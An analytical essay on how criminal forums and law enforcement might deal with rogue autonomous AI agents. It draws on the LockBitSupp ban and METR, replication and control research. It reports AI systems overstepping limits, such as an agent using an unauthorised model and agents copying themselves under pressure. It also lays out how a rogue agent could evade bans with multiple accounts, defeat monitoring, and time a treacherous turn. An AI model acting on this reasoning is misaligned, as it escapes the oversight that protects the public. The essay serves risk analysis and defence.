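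The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* says that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The attacks included the theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and an attack on a backup service that gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

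Eleven days after the warning, news broke that hackers had entered an unclassified system used by the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies, reportedly with ARTEX. SecurityWeek's *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026) said it was unclear who was responsible. Mint's *US spy agencies hit by cybersecurity breach* reported early suspicions of China, based partly on the use of a Chinese engineer's tool. The tool's use is weak evidence, since anyone could have downloaded it.

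Criminals who use the same software may face no more pressure than before if the United States concludes that China was behind the breach. If it concludes that criminals were responsible, they could face the kind of response that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack. Such a response might not be visible for a long time, since the XSS investigation lasted four years before the arrest in Kyiv.

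## Whether criminal communities could identify and exclude an autonomous AI agent

Nobody has documented a case in which criminals expelled an autonomous AI agent because it drew state retaliation, so any answer must be inferred from how criminals have treated one another. The most informative case is LockBitSupp, the account that spoke for the ransomware group LockBit. The forums XSS and Exploit banned the account in January 2024.

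Suppose an agent that nobody controls buys a stolen login on a forum and uses it to shut down a hospital network. To exclude it, the forum's members would have to do four things:

- link the attack to an account
- expect the state's response to fall on them
- agree to act, or persuade an administrator to
- impose a loss that matters, because it either discourages another attack or takes away something the agent needs for one

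If each of these four had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

None of them requires anyone to know that an AI runs the account. Administrators ban accounts for what they do and often don't know who runs them. Knowing would still help, because members could look for other accounts with the same habits and ask which hosting or AI company the agent depends on. But AI-written posts would be weak evidence of an AI agent, since many human members use chatbots to write theirs.

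Criminal forums already ban suspected bots. ReliaQuest found in 2021 that members grew suspicious of accounts with no posts and no reputation score, and of anyone who asked a seller which company he had access to. An agent that posted regularly and avoided such naive questions would not raise suspicion on either ground.

### Linking an attack to an account

Ransomware groups usually sign their attacks, but they can't always tell who carried out an attack. Sophos' *LockBit in Action* reports that LockBit's operators denied attacking Britain's Royal Mail and later admitted it, apparently because they hadn't known what one of their affiliates was doing.

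An accused criminal can also claim to have been framed. In January 2024 suspicion fell on LockBit after a breach at AN Security, a St Petersburg security company with links to the Russian state. According to Flare's *Dark Web Drama*, LockBitSupp accused the rival group Clop of staging the attack, and an XSS member agreed that it looked like a setup. Security Blue Team's *Understanding the LockBit Ransomware Breach* quotes a leaked chat about an encrypted target in Moscow. One participant said someone had hijacked the affiliate's account, and suspected Russia's FSB or competitors. Security Blue Team thinks the affiliate probably did attack a Russian organisation.

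An agent would not need to claim responsibility for its attacks. The broker who sold the login used in an attack would probably be the best witness against it, because he knows which account bought the login and could recognise the victim in the news. But to accuse the buyer, he would have to admit that he had supplied the login.

He might also doubt that the police would pursue him, because after the AI attacks of 2026 officials mostly went after the companies that had built the agents. Criminals who expected the same again might welcome a scandal that kept investigators busy elsewhere. If the agent had no identifiable developer, investigators would have few leads except its suppliers, such as the broker, the hosting company and whoever laundered its money. These suppliers would have the strongest reason both to get rid of the agent and to hide that they had dealt with it.

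### Why criminals might expel it

Administrators of criminal forums have expelled very profitable members. XSS and Exploit closed the accounts of DarkSide, Avaddon and REvil in 2021. In 2024 they banned the representative of LockBit, which was by far the biggest group of the previous year, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*. ReliaQuest argues that administrators who don't enforce their rules risk losing everything, and that lax enforcement helped end many criminal platforms.

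An agent would probably have fewer defenders than any of those groups. Criminals who have worked together for years often know enough to send each other to prison, which gives each a reason not to cheat the others. Economists call such security a hostage, and a criminal can also offer one by revealing his real name or meeting a partner in person. An agent has no body to arrest and no shared past, so its partners would have less reason to trust it.

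An autonomous agent might also lack friends in the community. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to cybercrime value the social connections and sense of community as much as the technical knowledge. An agent that only bought and sold would be a convenient target after a scandal, because an administrator could ban it without upsetting any old associates and then announce that he had dealt with the problem.

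### Why they might leave it alone

The groups that administrators banned in 2021 and 2024 wanted to be known by name because affiliates and victims responded to the brand. An agent that bought logins and sold stolen data could operate without a brand, using dozens of accounts. Human criminals also use multiple accounts. Krebs on Security's *How Did Authorities Identify the Alleged Lockbit Boss?* (2024) traces the many forum identities of Dmitry Khoroshev, the Russian whom the United States charged as LockBitSupp, over a 14-year career. But each extra identity takes a person more time, while an agent could probably run ten almost as easily as one.

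Brokers would also profit from an agent that bought a lot of logins, and forums would earn escrow fees on the deals. A ban on AI agents would be even easier to evade than the 2021 bans on ransomware advertising, because nobody would have to mention AI in an advertisement.

Many deals never appear on a forum. LockBitSupp and the broker who later accused him dealt in private messages, which other members could read only because the broker published the log. An agent that paid its suppliers promptly would give nobody a reason to publish its messages.

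Administrators might also fear revenge. After the Exploit forum banned ransomware advertising, attackers flooded it with traffic, and ReliaQuest reports that suspicion fell on members the forum had expelled. An agent that could shut down a hospital network could presumably do more damage to a forum than that.

On balance, criminals seem likely to expel an agent that cheats them and to tolerate one that pays what it owes, even if the agent that pays is more dangerous to all of them. The LockBitSupp case supports this.

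### The broker who brought down LockBitSupp's accounts

Shortly before Christmas 2023, a broker gave LockBitSupp a login that gave full control of a company's network. Flare's *LockBit’s Conversation on XSS Forum with an Initial Access Broker* (2024) reproduces their chat as the broker later posted it. The broker said he had wanted to sell the login outright and asked what percentage he would get instead. LockBitSupp replied that they would decide after the victim paid, and that he didn't much like buying from an "unverified supplier", who might have sold the same login to others.

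On 28 January LockBitSupp reported that the company had paid after a month of negotiation. He rejected the broker's request for 25 per cent and offered to treat that first login as an ordinary purchase. He proposed paying 10 per cent for future victims, rising by one point with each successful attack to a maximum of 20. The broker demanded $4 million and took the dispute to XSS, using an account he had opened less than three weeks earlier.

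An XSS administrator told LockBitSupp to pay the broker 10 per cent. He refused, and on 30 January XSS banned him and marked him as a "ripper", forum slang for a cheat. Exploit then banned him too. He said this was normal because Russian-language forums exclude anyone another forum has banned.

In *This Forum is a Bunch of Communists and They Set Me Up*, Sentsova and DiMaggio say they think the ruling was unfair. XSS usually requires a complainant to prove that the two sides agreed on a price, and the administrator accepted that they hadn't in this case. LockBitSupp claimed that the administrator was friends with a former moderator who disliked him. Sentsova and DiMaggio couldn't confirm the friendship but found bias plausible. They also suggest that rivals may have wanted to discredit LockBitSupp, or that members resented him for showing off his success. Most members who commented on the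 dispute found his reasons for not paying unpersuasive, according to *LockBitSupp banned as a ripper* (2024).

The administrator also reminded members that XSS prohibited ransomware. But LockBitSupp had discussed it there since March 2021, and nobody had punished him.

The ban is good evidence that administrators will act against a leading criminal, even on a newcomer's complaint and a weak case. But LockBitSupp lost his accounts because he wouldn't share a ransom, so the ban is poor evidence that administrators will act against such a criminal to protect everyone from the police. He had kept his accounts after LockBit attacked hospitals near Paris and in Toronto in 2022, and Sentsova and DiMaggio don't mention the AN Security breach among the possible reasons for the ban.

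He was also able to appeal to another forum, RAMP, and on 4 February its administrator ruled in his favour because the chat contained no agreed price. XSS and Exploit kept their bans. Searchlight Cyber's *RAMP* says the forum was less active than the other two, probably in part because of what it cost to join.

### What the ban cost him

LockBitSupp's refusal to pay gives a rough idea of what he thought his accounts on the two forums were worth. If the $4 million was the 25 per cent that the broker had asked for, the ransom was $16 million, and he owed a tenth of it, $1.6 million. If the ruling applied only to the fifth that LockBit's operators normally kept, he owed $320,000. He presumably knew that he would be banned if he refused. So either he valued the accounts at less than he owed, or he expected to win on appeal, or he didn't want other brokers to learn that complaining worked. He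 may also have refused out of pride. Trend Micro, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), said he behaved like someone who was "too big to fail" and showed disdain for the arbitrator.

On 19 February, less than three weeks after he was banned, police seized LockBit's servers, and he couldn't use XSS or Exploit to reassure his affiliates. Trend Micro thinks the group would have been in a better position if he could have. A broker called dealfixer then advertised access for sale to anyone except LockBit. Dealfixer may have been put off by the unpaid broker's complaint, but he could just as well have feared that the police were watching LockBit's partners.

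That uncertainty affects most of the evidence. LockBit's attacks fell sharply after the seizure, and more than two-thirds of the 95 victims it then listed were reposts of old ones. But the police had also published details of its affiliates and internal systems, which would have hurt any group. To isolate the effect of the ban, someone would have to compare LockBit's recruitment and purchases of access during those three weeks with those in the weeks before. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and three weeks may be too short to show much.

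After the ban, people who appeared to be LockBit affiliates were still using XSS under their own nicknames, and they discussed the seizure there the day after it happened. LockBit also stayed in business. It announced its September 2025 relaunch on RAMP, opened a new leak site that December, and then named more than 100 alleged victims, according to Arete's *LockBit 5.0*. Other leading criminals were still willing to deal with it. SOCRadar quotes an exchange on RAMP in which DragonForce proposed a cartel with LockBit and Qilin, and LockBit replied, "I completely agree with you."

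### An agent with ten accounts

In the original model, a ban deterred the attacker only if *qF*, the chance of exclusion times its cost to him, exceeded his net gain of $3.9 million.

Suppose an agent has *m* accounts instead of one, and replacing a banned account costs *K*. This includes any entry fee, the forfeited deposit and the income lost while the new account earns other members' trust. If members identify the guilty account, they also recognise each of the others as belonging to the same agent with probability *r*. The expected loss is then

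*qK* × [1 + *r*(*m* − 1)].

Rapid7's *Selling Ransomware Breaches* (2024) gives a realistic entry price. RAMP admitted people who had been active on XSS and Exploit for at least two months, had posted at least ten times and had a good reputation. Anyone else could pay $500 to join. The table uses this fee plus the $5,000 deposit that some ransomware operators require, with *q* still at 0.8 and an assumed total income of $1 million a year, divided equally among the accounts. It compares a replacement account that earns nothing for two months with one that earns nothing for five years.

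| | Expected loss if trust takes two months to rebuild | Expected loss if it takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| One account | $138,000 | $4.00 million |
| Ten accounts, and members recognise only the guilty one | $18,000 | $404,000 |
| Ten accounts, and members recognise all of them | $177,000 | $4.04 million |

If trust takes only two months to rebuild, a ban deters neither humans nor AI agents. If it takes five years, a ban is just enough to deter someone with a single account, but falls far short against an agent with ten accounts unless members have at least a 96 per cent chance of recognising each of the other nine. The agent would probably lose even less than the table shows, because it could move business from the banned account to the others.

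The chance of recognising the other accounts therefore matters as much as the severity of the ban. Darkode's members often recognised returning scammers. Human scammers tend to reuse contact details, phrases and habits. An agent could avoid some of these mistakes, but ten accounts running on the same model might share mannerisms that nobody had told the agent to vary. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

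The model also assumes that losing income would change what the agent does. If it wouldn't, a ban could still work by cutting the agent off from logins and tools, but only if members closed all ten accounts and brokers refused to sell to it privately.

### Making new accounts expensive

Forums could raise *K* by asking for larger deposits. They can enforce this penalty because administrators already hold the money. When a member claimed in May 2021 that DarkSide owed him money, the XSS administrator began paying compensation from DarkSide's deposit and invited other claimants to come forward, according to *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (2021). The rules divided the money among cheated members in proportion to their losses. They apparently offered nothing to members who had suffered only from the police attention that DarkSide had attracted. To deter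 provocative attacks, a forum would need a new rule for confiscating deposits.

Vouching could help more, because it creates a record of who let whom in. LockBit's control panel had a field that seems to have recorded which affiliate referred a new one. If a recruit causes a disaster, administrators can use these records to find his sponsors and anyone else those sponsors brought in. This is one of the few practical ways to expose an agent's other accounts.

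But an agent could vouch for its own new accounts. Darkode gave each member two invitations and required only one sponsor, so an agent with one account could have added two more, and those two could have added another four. Newcomers with no sponsor could apply through an interview, which an AI might well pass. Lusthaus reports that about 95 per cent of Darkode applications with a known outcome succeeded. Some forums require more sponsors, or sponsors who have been members for several years. Such rules would slow an agent down, though it could prepare accounts long before it needed them.

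Long reputations are harder to fake, but it may be possible to buy one. ReliaQuest describes a member of a Russian-language forum who advertised a reputable account on another forum. The other members were shocked and had him expelled, so such sales evidently carried some risk. If they became common, replacing a banned account would cost at most slightly more than the market price of an old one.

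All these measures also burden human newcomers. A $50,000 deposit would exceed the $40,000 an affiliate earns from the smallest ransom some operators allow. A five-year wait would exclude almost everyone who might replace members who retire or go to prison. Lusthaus notes that even a $100 entry fee can keep out inexperienced youngsters. An agent with stolen money and no rent to pay might overcome such barriers more easily than a talented 19-year-old. Established members might still support the measures, which would reduce competition.

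After the police seizure, LockBit's leader, LockBitSupp, said he had checked all his affiliates' activity for infiltrators and removed those who had never brought in a ransom. He also began to require a deposit. Checking for past ransoms can expose an undercover police officer, who isn't supposed to extort anyone, but an agent that had already extorted several companies would pass.

### Informing on the agent

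A criminal who can't get an agent banned could report it to the police, a security researcher or the company whose servers it uses, without needing anyone else's agreement. Removing that requirement from the rough calculation with four 70 per cent chances raises the overall chance of success from 24 to 34 per cent.

Criminals sometimes inform on each other. In June 2024 the FBI's Bryan Vorndran said that Khoroshev, whom the authorities identify as LockBitSupp, had named other ransomware operators in the hope of lenient treatment, Computer Weekly reported. The claim should be treated with some caution, because the FBI benefits when criminals distrust one another, and LockBitSupp says the authorities have the wrong man. Police had already announced in February that LockBitSupp had "engaged with law enforcement". Less than an hour later, Trend Micro saw Telegram messages about rumours that he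 was a snitch. If the FBI's account is true, he informed to help himself and harm his competitors, not to restrain attacks. Vorndran also said the FBI would not go easy on him, which won't encourage others to inform.

A reward could make informing more attractive. The United States has offered $10 million for information on LockBit's leaders, according to SecurityWeek. In the earlier example, finding the attacker would have cost a criminal $50,000 more than he expected to lose from a crackdown, so a reward of more than $50,000 would have made the search worthwhile. No government is known to have offered a reward for information on a rogue AI agent, but one could easily copy the US policy.

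Informing on the agent could also do far more damage than a ban. A broker might know the agent's payment addresses and the servers it connected from. A hosting company could then check whether several accounts used the same server, and investigators could check whether they shared funds. Either match would link accounts that looked unrelated on the forum. If the agent relied on a commercial AI model, the company running it could cut off the agent's access, as Anthropic has done to human attackers.

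Exposure doesn't always end a criminal operation, however. The 2025 leak of LockBit's database exposed nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses, according to Arete's *LockBit Ransomware Leak 2025 Exposes Internal Data*, but the group relaunched four months later. An agent that had copied itself to servers in several countries might recover faster, because if one server were lost, the other copies would keep running. A "bulletproof" hosting company might also ignore a complaint about the agent.

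Other criminals would probably see informing on an AI as less of a betrayal than informing on a colleague, since it wouldn't send anyone else they knew to prison. But the informer might go to prison himself, because the agent's servers could hold a record of every login it had bought and the account that sold it. A broker who helped the police find those servers would then also be giving them evidence against himself.

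## Whether a rogue AI agent would keep a low profile

Criminals would have little reason to expel a rogue AI agent that never brought a crackdown, and the police might not look for it. Such an agent could still commit small frauds for years while avoiding the crimes that make headlines, much as the Sicilian Mafia went on collecting protection money after it stopped setting off bombs.

### The income from loud and quiet crime

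Suppose an agent earns *r* dollars a month, and each month there is a probability *h* that someone shuts it down for good. If it collects each month's income before facing that risk, it earns *r* in the first month, *r*(1 − *h*) on average in the second, *r*(1 − *h*)² in the third, and so on. On average, it earns *r*/*h* in total and lasts 1/*h* months.

In a hypothetical example, a rogue agent chooses between loud and quiet crime. Loud crime, such as extorting hospitals, earns $100,000 a month with a 25 per cent monthly risk of shutdown, so the agent lasts four months on average and earns $400,000. Quiet crime earns only $20,000 a month, but the monthly risk is 2 per cent, so the agent lasts 50 months on average and earns $1 million.

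An agent that cares only about the first *T* months expects *r*[1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*]/*h*, which can reverse the order.

| How far ahead the agent plans | Loud crime | Quiet crime |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $231,000 | $59,000 |
| 12 months | $387,000 | $215,000 |
| 26 months | $400,000 | $409,000 |
| No limit | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

Quiet crime moves ahead only in the 26th month, so an agent has to plan more than two years ahead before patience pays.

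The choice also depends on how much quiet conduct lowers the risk. Quiet crime brings in a fifth of the income in this example, so even an agent with unlimited patience should choose it only if the risk is less than a fifth as high, or below 5 per cent a month. In Lessing's terms, *c*, the discount for good behaviour, must be above 0.8, and here it is 0.92. The overall strength of policing doesn't affect this comparison. If the police became twice as good at catching both kinds of agent, both expected total incomes would halve and quiet crime would still earn more.

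An agent has less reason to keep quiet if it also faces a risk that doesn't depend on its conduct. Suppose every agent faces an extra 3.75 percentage points of monthly risk, perhaps because the company that provides its model might withdraw it. The monthly risk becomes 28.75 per cent for loud crime and 5.75 per cent for quiet crime, and both earn about $348,000. If the background risk is any higher, loud crime earns more, just as an indiscriminate crackdown removes criminals' reason to restrain each other.

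### The case for waiting

METR, which later reported on the Hugging Face attack, described the danger of rogue AI agents in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It also reports that AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate as a reason to require stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

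One argument for giving the threat of state retaliation less weight is that an agent can spread without doing much damage. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts that some replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. But it argues that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult, and cites a RAND report that explores measures as drastic as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. No government would take such disruptive measures to stop an agent that commits petty fraud, so a quiet agent gets some leniency even if nobody intends it.

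Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the standard argument for waiting. People who discover that an AI system has aims they don't share will often shut it down or modify it, which could prevent it from achieving those aims. The system therefore has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on its own aims once nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this switch a "treacherous turn".

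Carlsmith is writing about a system that people still control, which can avoid suspicion by doing its job. A rogue agent has to pay for its servers, so it can't stay idle, but it could earn the money in ways that nobody would report.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will correct them, because more strategic systems can better anticipate the correction. If so, the first rogue agents would tend to be easy to notice and catch, and later ones harder. A year without incidents could then mean either that no agents had escaped or that those that had were more careful.

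### Reasons to hurry

Waiting also carries risks. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system whose developer is still training it. Further training might change its goals, or the developer might replace it with another model. The system would weigh that risk against the better chance of success it would have later. If it had a 10 per cent chance of seizing power now and would have a 30 per cent chance in a year, waiting would be worthwhile only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of getting through the year with its goals intact.

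A rogue agent that runs its own copy of a model escapes most of that pressure because no developer can retrain it. An agent that rents access to a company's model still faces it, since the company can change the model or cut off the agent at any time.

Even an agent with its own copy may have to worry about rivals. Another forum post, *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, describes a hypothetical early AGI (a general-purpose AI system with goals of its own) that expects competitors to appear soon. If it thinks they will create a world without anything it values, it may attempt a takeover that will probably fail. But if it expects them to want something fairly similar to what it wants, it may prefer to keep a low profile and let one of them take over.

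Both posts are about taking over the world, but a rogue agent that lives on fraud has less extreme options. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that an AI's trade-offs become much more complex once it can't take over easily. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested that an AI might trade, negotiate or openly argue for its values. Another expected some systems to act too early and others to wait too long, whether or not that was rational. That seems the safest prediction, because an agent can be very good at hacking and still have poor judgement about when to act.

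Trying to finish a task gives today's agents a more ordinary reason to act conspicuously. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video on METR's research, a model's main motive for acting without permission in mid-2026 is to get more computing power before its allowance runs out. In one case Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to use a particular older model, but the account it needed had no credit left, so it searched online for someone offering a free model and used that instead. An agent with such an aim plans hours or days ahead and gains nothing from still running next year. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have been focused mainly on how a single test was scored.

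However, an agent that only wants to finish a task might stop once it has finished, and so not become a lasting problem. The agents that last for years would be the unusual ones whose aims require them to keep running and whose conduct hasn't got them caught. Current agents may therefore be a poor guide to how these would behave.

Lack of money could also make an agent impatient. Air and colleagues found that their smallest successful models needed one processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. An income of $20,000 would easily cover that, but there is little evidence that an agent could earn it. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. Four days is a short time to start a business, and newer models may do better. But with $5,000 and no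 income, an agent on one such processor would run out of money in roughly three to seven months. As its money ran low, it would have less reason to care about the long run, and a risky crime would look more attractive.

### What the tests measure

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the evaluation that comes closest to testing whether an agent could stay unnoticed. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR asked whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust.

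Poor judgement was one of the agents' main weaknesses. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and put together 32 strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at identifying the effective ones, 80,000 Hours reports. With only 32 strategies, a modestly skilled model could score that low through bad luck, but a good strategist almost certainly wouldn't. Agents also drew attention to themselves, for example by giving incoherent justifications.

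The same researcher estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving Claude within days, or weeks at most, because Claude would have to take many actions to achieve anything. Inside such a company, *h* is therefore close to one for any agent that tries to do much, and an agent would have to do almost nothing to avoid notice. A rogue agent on rented servers might face less scrutiny. Developers have released stronger models since March 2026, so the finding may be out of date.

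Replication tests measure whether a model can copy itself when someone tells it to. Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. They excluded runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 per cent), although it installed a different model because it had no access to the files that make up Claude. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. In another demonstration, one instruction produced a chain of copies across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

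Each server had one simple flaw and no extra defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle. They didn't test whether the agents could avoid notice, and the agents had no reason to try.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, included persistence, meaning the ability to keep access to servers and stay outside human control, and models struggled with it. In 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model could do that by succeeding on only about 7 per cent of tries. Ten tries are reasonable for someone writing software, but an agent that needs to stay unnoticed may get caught the first time it fails.

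The evidence is mixed on whether models would try to spread without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute found, however, that models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and then refused the task. A model skilled at keeping a low profile would presumably do the same, so good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret.

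### Competition among copies

If there are many copies of a rogue agent, those that spread fastest may matter more than those that earn the most over their lives. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses agents that consist of a few text files and rent access to an AI company's model. They can copy themselves far more easily than a model can, since the files take up only about 50 kilobytes. The essay argues that once such agents spread outside human control, the ones best at spreading will become the most common.

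Loud crime can win that competition. Suppose every copy spends all its income on new copies at $50,000 each, and then all copies, old and new, face that month's risk of shutdown. Quiet copies multiply by 1.4 × 0.98, or 1.37, each month, and loud copies by 3 × 0.75, or 2.25. After six months, one quiet copy becomes about 7 and one loud copy about 130. Loud copies spread faster whenever a new copy costs less than about $241,000, even though a single quiet copy earns more over its life. The example assumes that there are always more victims and that the police don't try harder as the loud copies multiply, so it overstates how long loud copies could keep growing at this rate.

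*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models alignment as the weight an AI gives to human welfare. In that model, if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of the others, alignment lasts only while monitors, developers or customers reliably impose losses on misaligned variants. Restraint among rogue agents probably also lasts only while unrestrained agents reliably suffer losses. In the example, sanctions would have to raise a loud copy's monthly risk from 25 per cent to more than 54 per cent before quiet copies spread faster.

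A commenter on the LessWrong essay expected these agents to produce many poorly funded offspring. Instead of giving one child a whole unit of a cryptocurrency, a parent could give a hundred children a hundredth of a unit each. If someone emptied one child's wallet, the other 99 could carry on. This would encourage conspicuous crime, because each child would need money soon and the loss of one would hardly affect the rest. The essay's author thought there might also be room for agents with fewer, better-funded offspring, perhaps later.

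Enforcement could instead make the population quieter, even if no copy decides to keep a low profile. The same commenter compared incomplete suppression to antibiotic resistance. If the police mostly catch loud copies, the quiet ones will survive and multiply.

This is all speculation so far. In a variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, self-replicating rogue AIs spread from mid-2026, but the agents behind the real attacks that summer were still running in their developers' tests.

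### Whether copies could restrain one another

One loud copy could endanger all the others, because investigators who catch it may find shared suppliers or payment records. Suppose there are 100 copies, and all are lost if the loud one is caught. Each of the other 99 would then have a 73.5 per cent chance of surviving each month, and its expected income would fall from $1 million to about $75,000, for a combined loss of about $92 million. The loud copy, if it planned only three months ahead, would expect to gain about $172,000. As when a ransomware affiliate attacks a hospital, most of the losses would fall on others.

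Copies have an advantage over human criminals, though. If they run on the same model with the same instructions, they will tend to make the same decision in the same circumstances, so a copy that decides to stay quiet can expect the others to do the same without deposits or bans.

But copies that share dispositions may still differ in their circumstances and in what they know. One may be nearly out of money, and another may not know that the small company it is attacking supplies a hospital. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance a month of facing circumstances in which it would commit a crime that draws attention, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 will do so in a given month. That assumes the copies' circumstances are unrelated. If they all misjudge how people would see a particular action, many could make the same mistake at once, and none could warn the others.

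Copies could share what they know, but communication can spread an attack as easily as prevent one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages, and hundreds still joined the attack.

The copies' dispositions might also change. The LessWrong essay notes that an agent can change by adding text to its own files, and a commenter expected agents to routinely deploy improved versions of themselves. A copy keeping a low profile would then have to find out which of the others it could still trust. It could refuse to send money to a copy that was attracting attention, or report it to a hosting company, but a report might also lead investigators back to the copy that made it.

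Policing would take money and effort that other copies could spend on growth. When commenters suggested releasing defensive agents to fight harmful ones, the essay's author raised a similar problem, which was that they would probably lose out, other things being equal, to replicators that didn't spend energy on anything useful.

### What quiet conduct would mean for detection

Police investigations often begin with a complaint, and a quiet agent would give people less to complain about. The companies whose services it uses would be better placed than the police to notice it. But according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an agent that wasn't visibly harming anyone would look like any other web application that uses a language model. The essay recommends that hosting companies, AI companies and financial services plan now how to recognise such agents and cut them off. They would face many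 false alarms, because legitimate software does many of the same things.

An agent that copies itself often is easier to notice. Air and colleagues point out that copying a whole model involves large file transfers and unusual processor use. But ordinary AI work involves these too, and each copy in their experiments took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up. By comparison, they cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. An agent trying to stay unnoticed for years would probably have to spread slowly, which would put it at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

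Criminals might object to a quiet agent even if they feared no crackdown, because an agent that ran small frauds day and night for the price of a server could take business from human fraudsters. But if competition were their concern, they would have no particular reason to oppose the most dangerous agents first.

A quiet agent could still get its suppliers into trouble later. If the risk of someone shutting it down is 2 per cent a month, there is about a 38 per cent chance that this happens within two years, and the agent's records could then incriminate its suppliers. A broker who had sold it stolen logins for those two years would be much more exposed than one who had made a single sale to a loud agent. A cautious broker might therefore refuse to deal with it, but only if he suspected that his customer was an AI agent.

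Pressure on loud agents could increase the total amount stolen. In the original example, an agent that switched to quiet crime out of fear would last 50 months on average instead of four, and would take $1 million instead of $400,000. Governments might accept the larger losses if the switch kept hospitals safe. But the agent would have almost four more years to gain money and access to better models, and on Carlsmith's argument a misaligned system would be waiting for such an opportunity.
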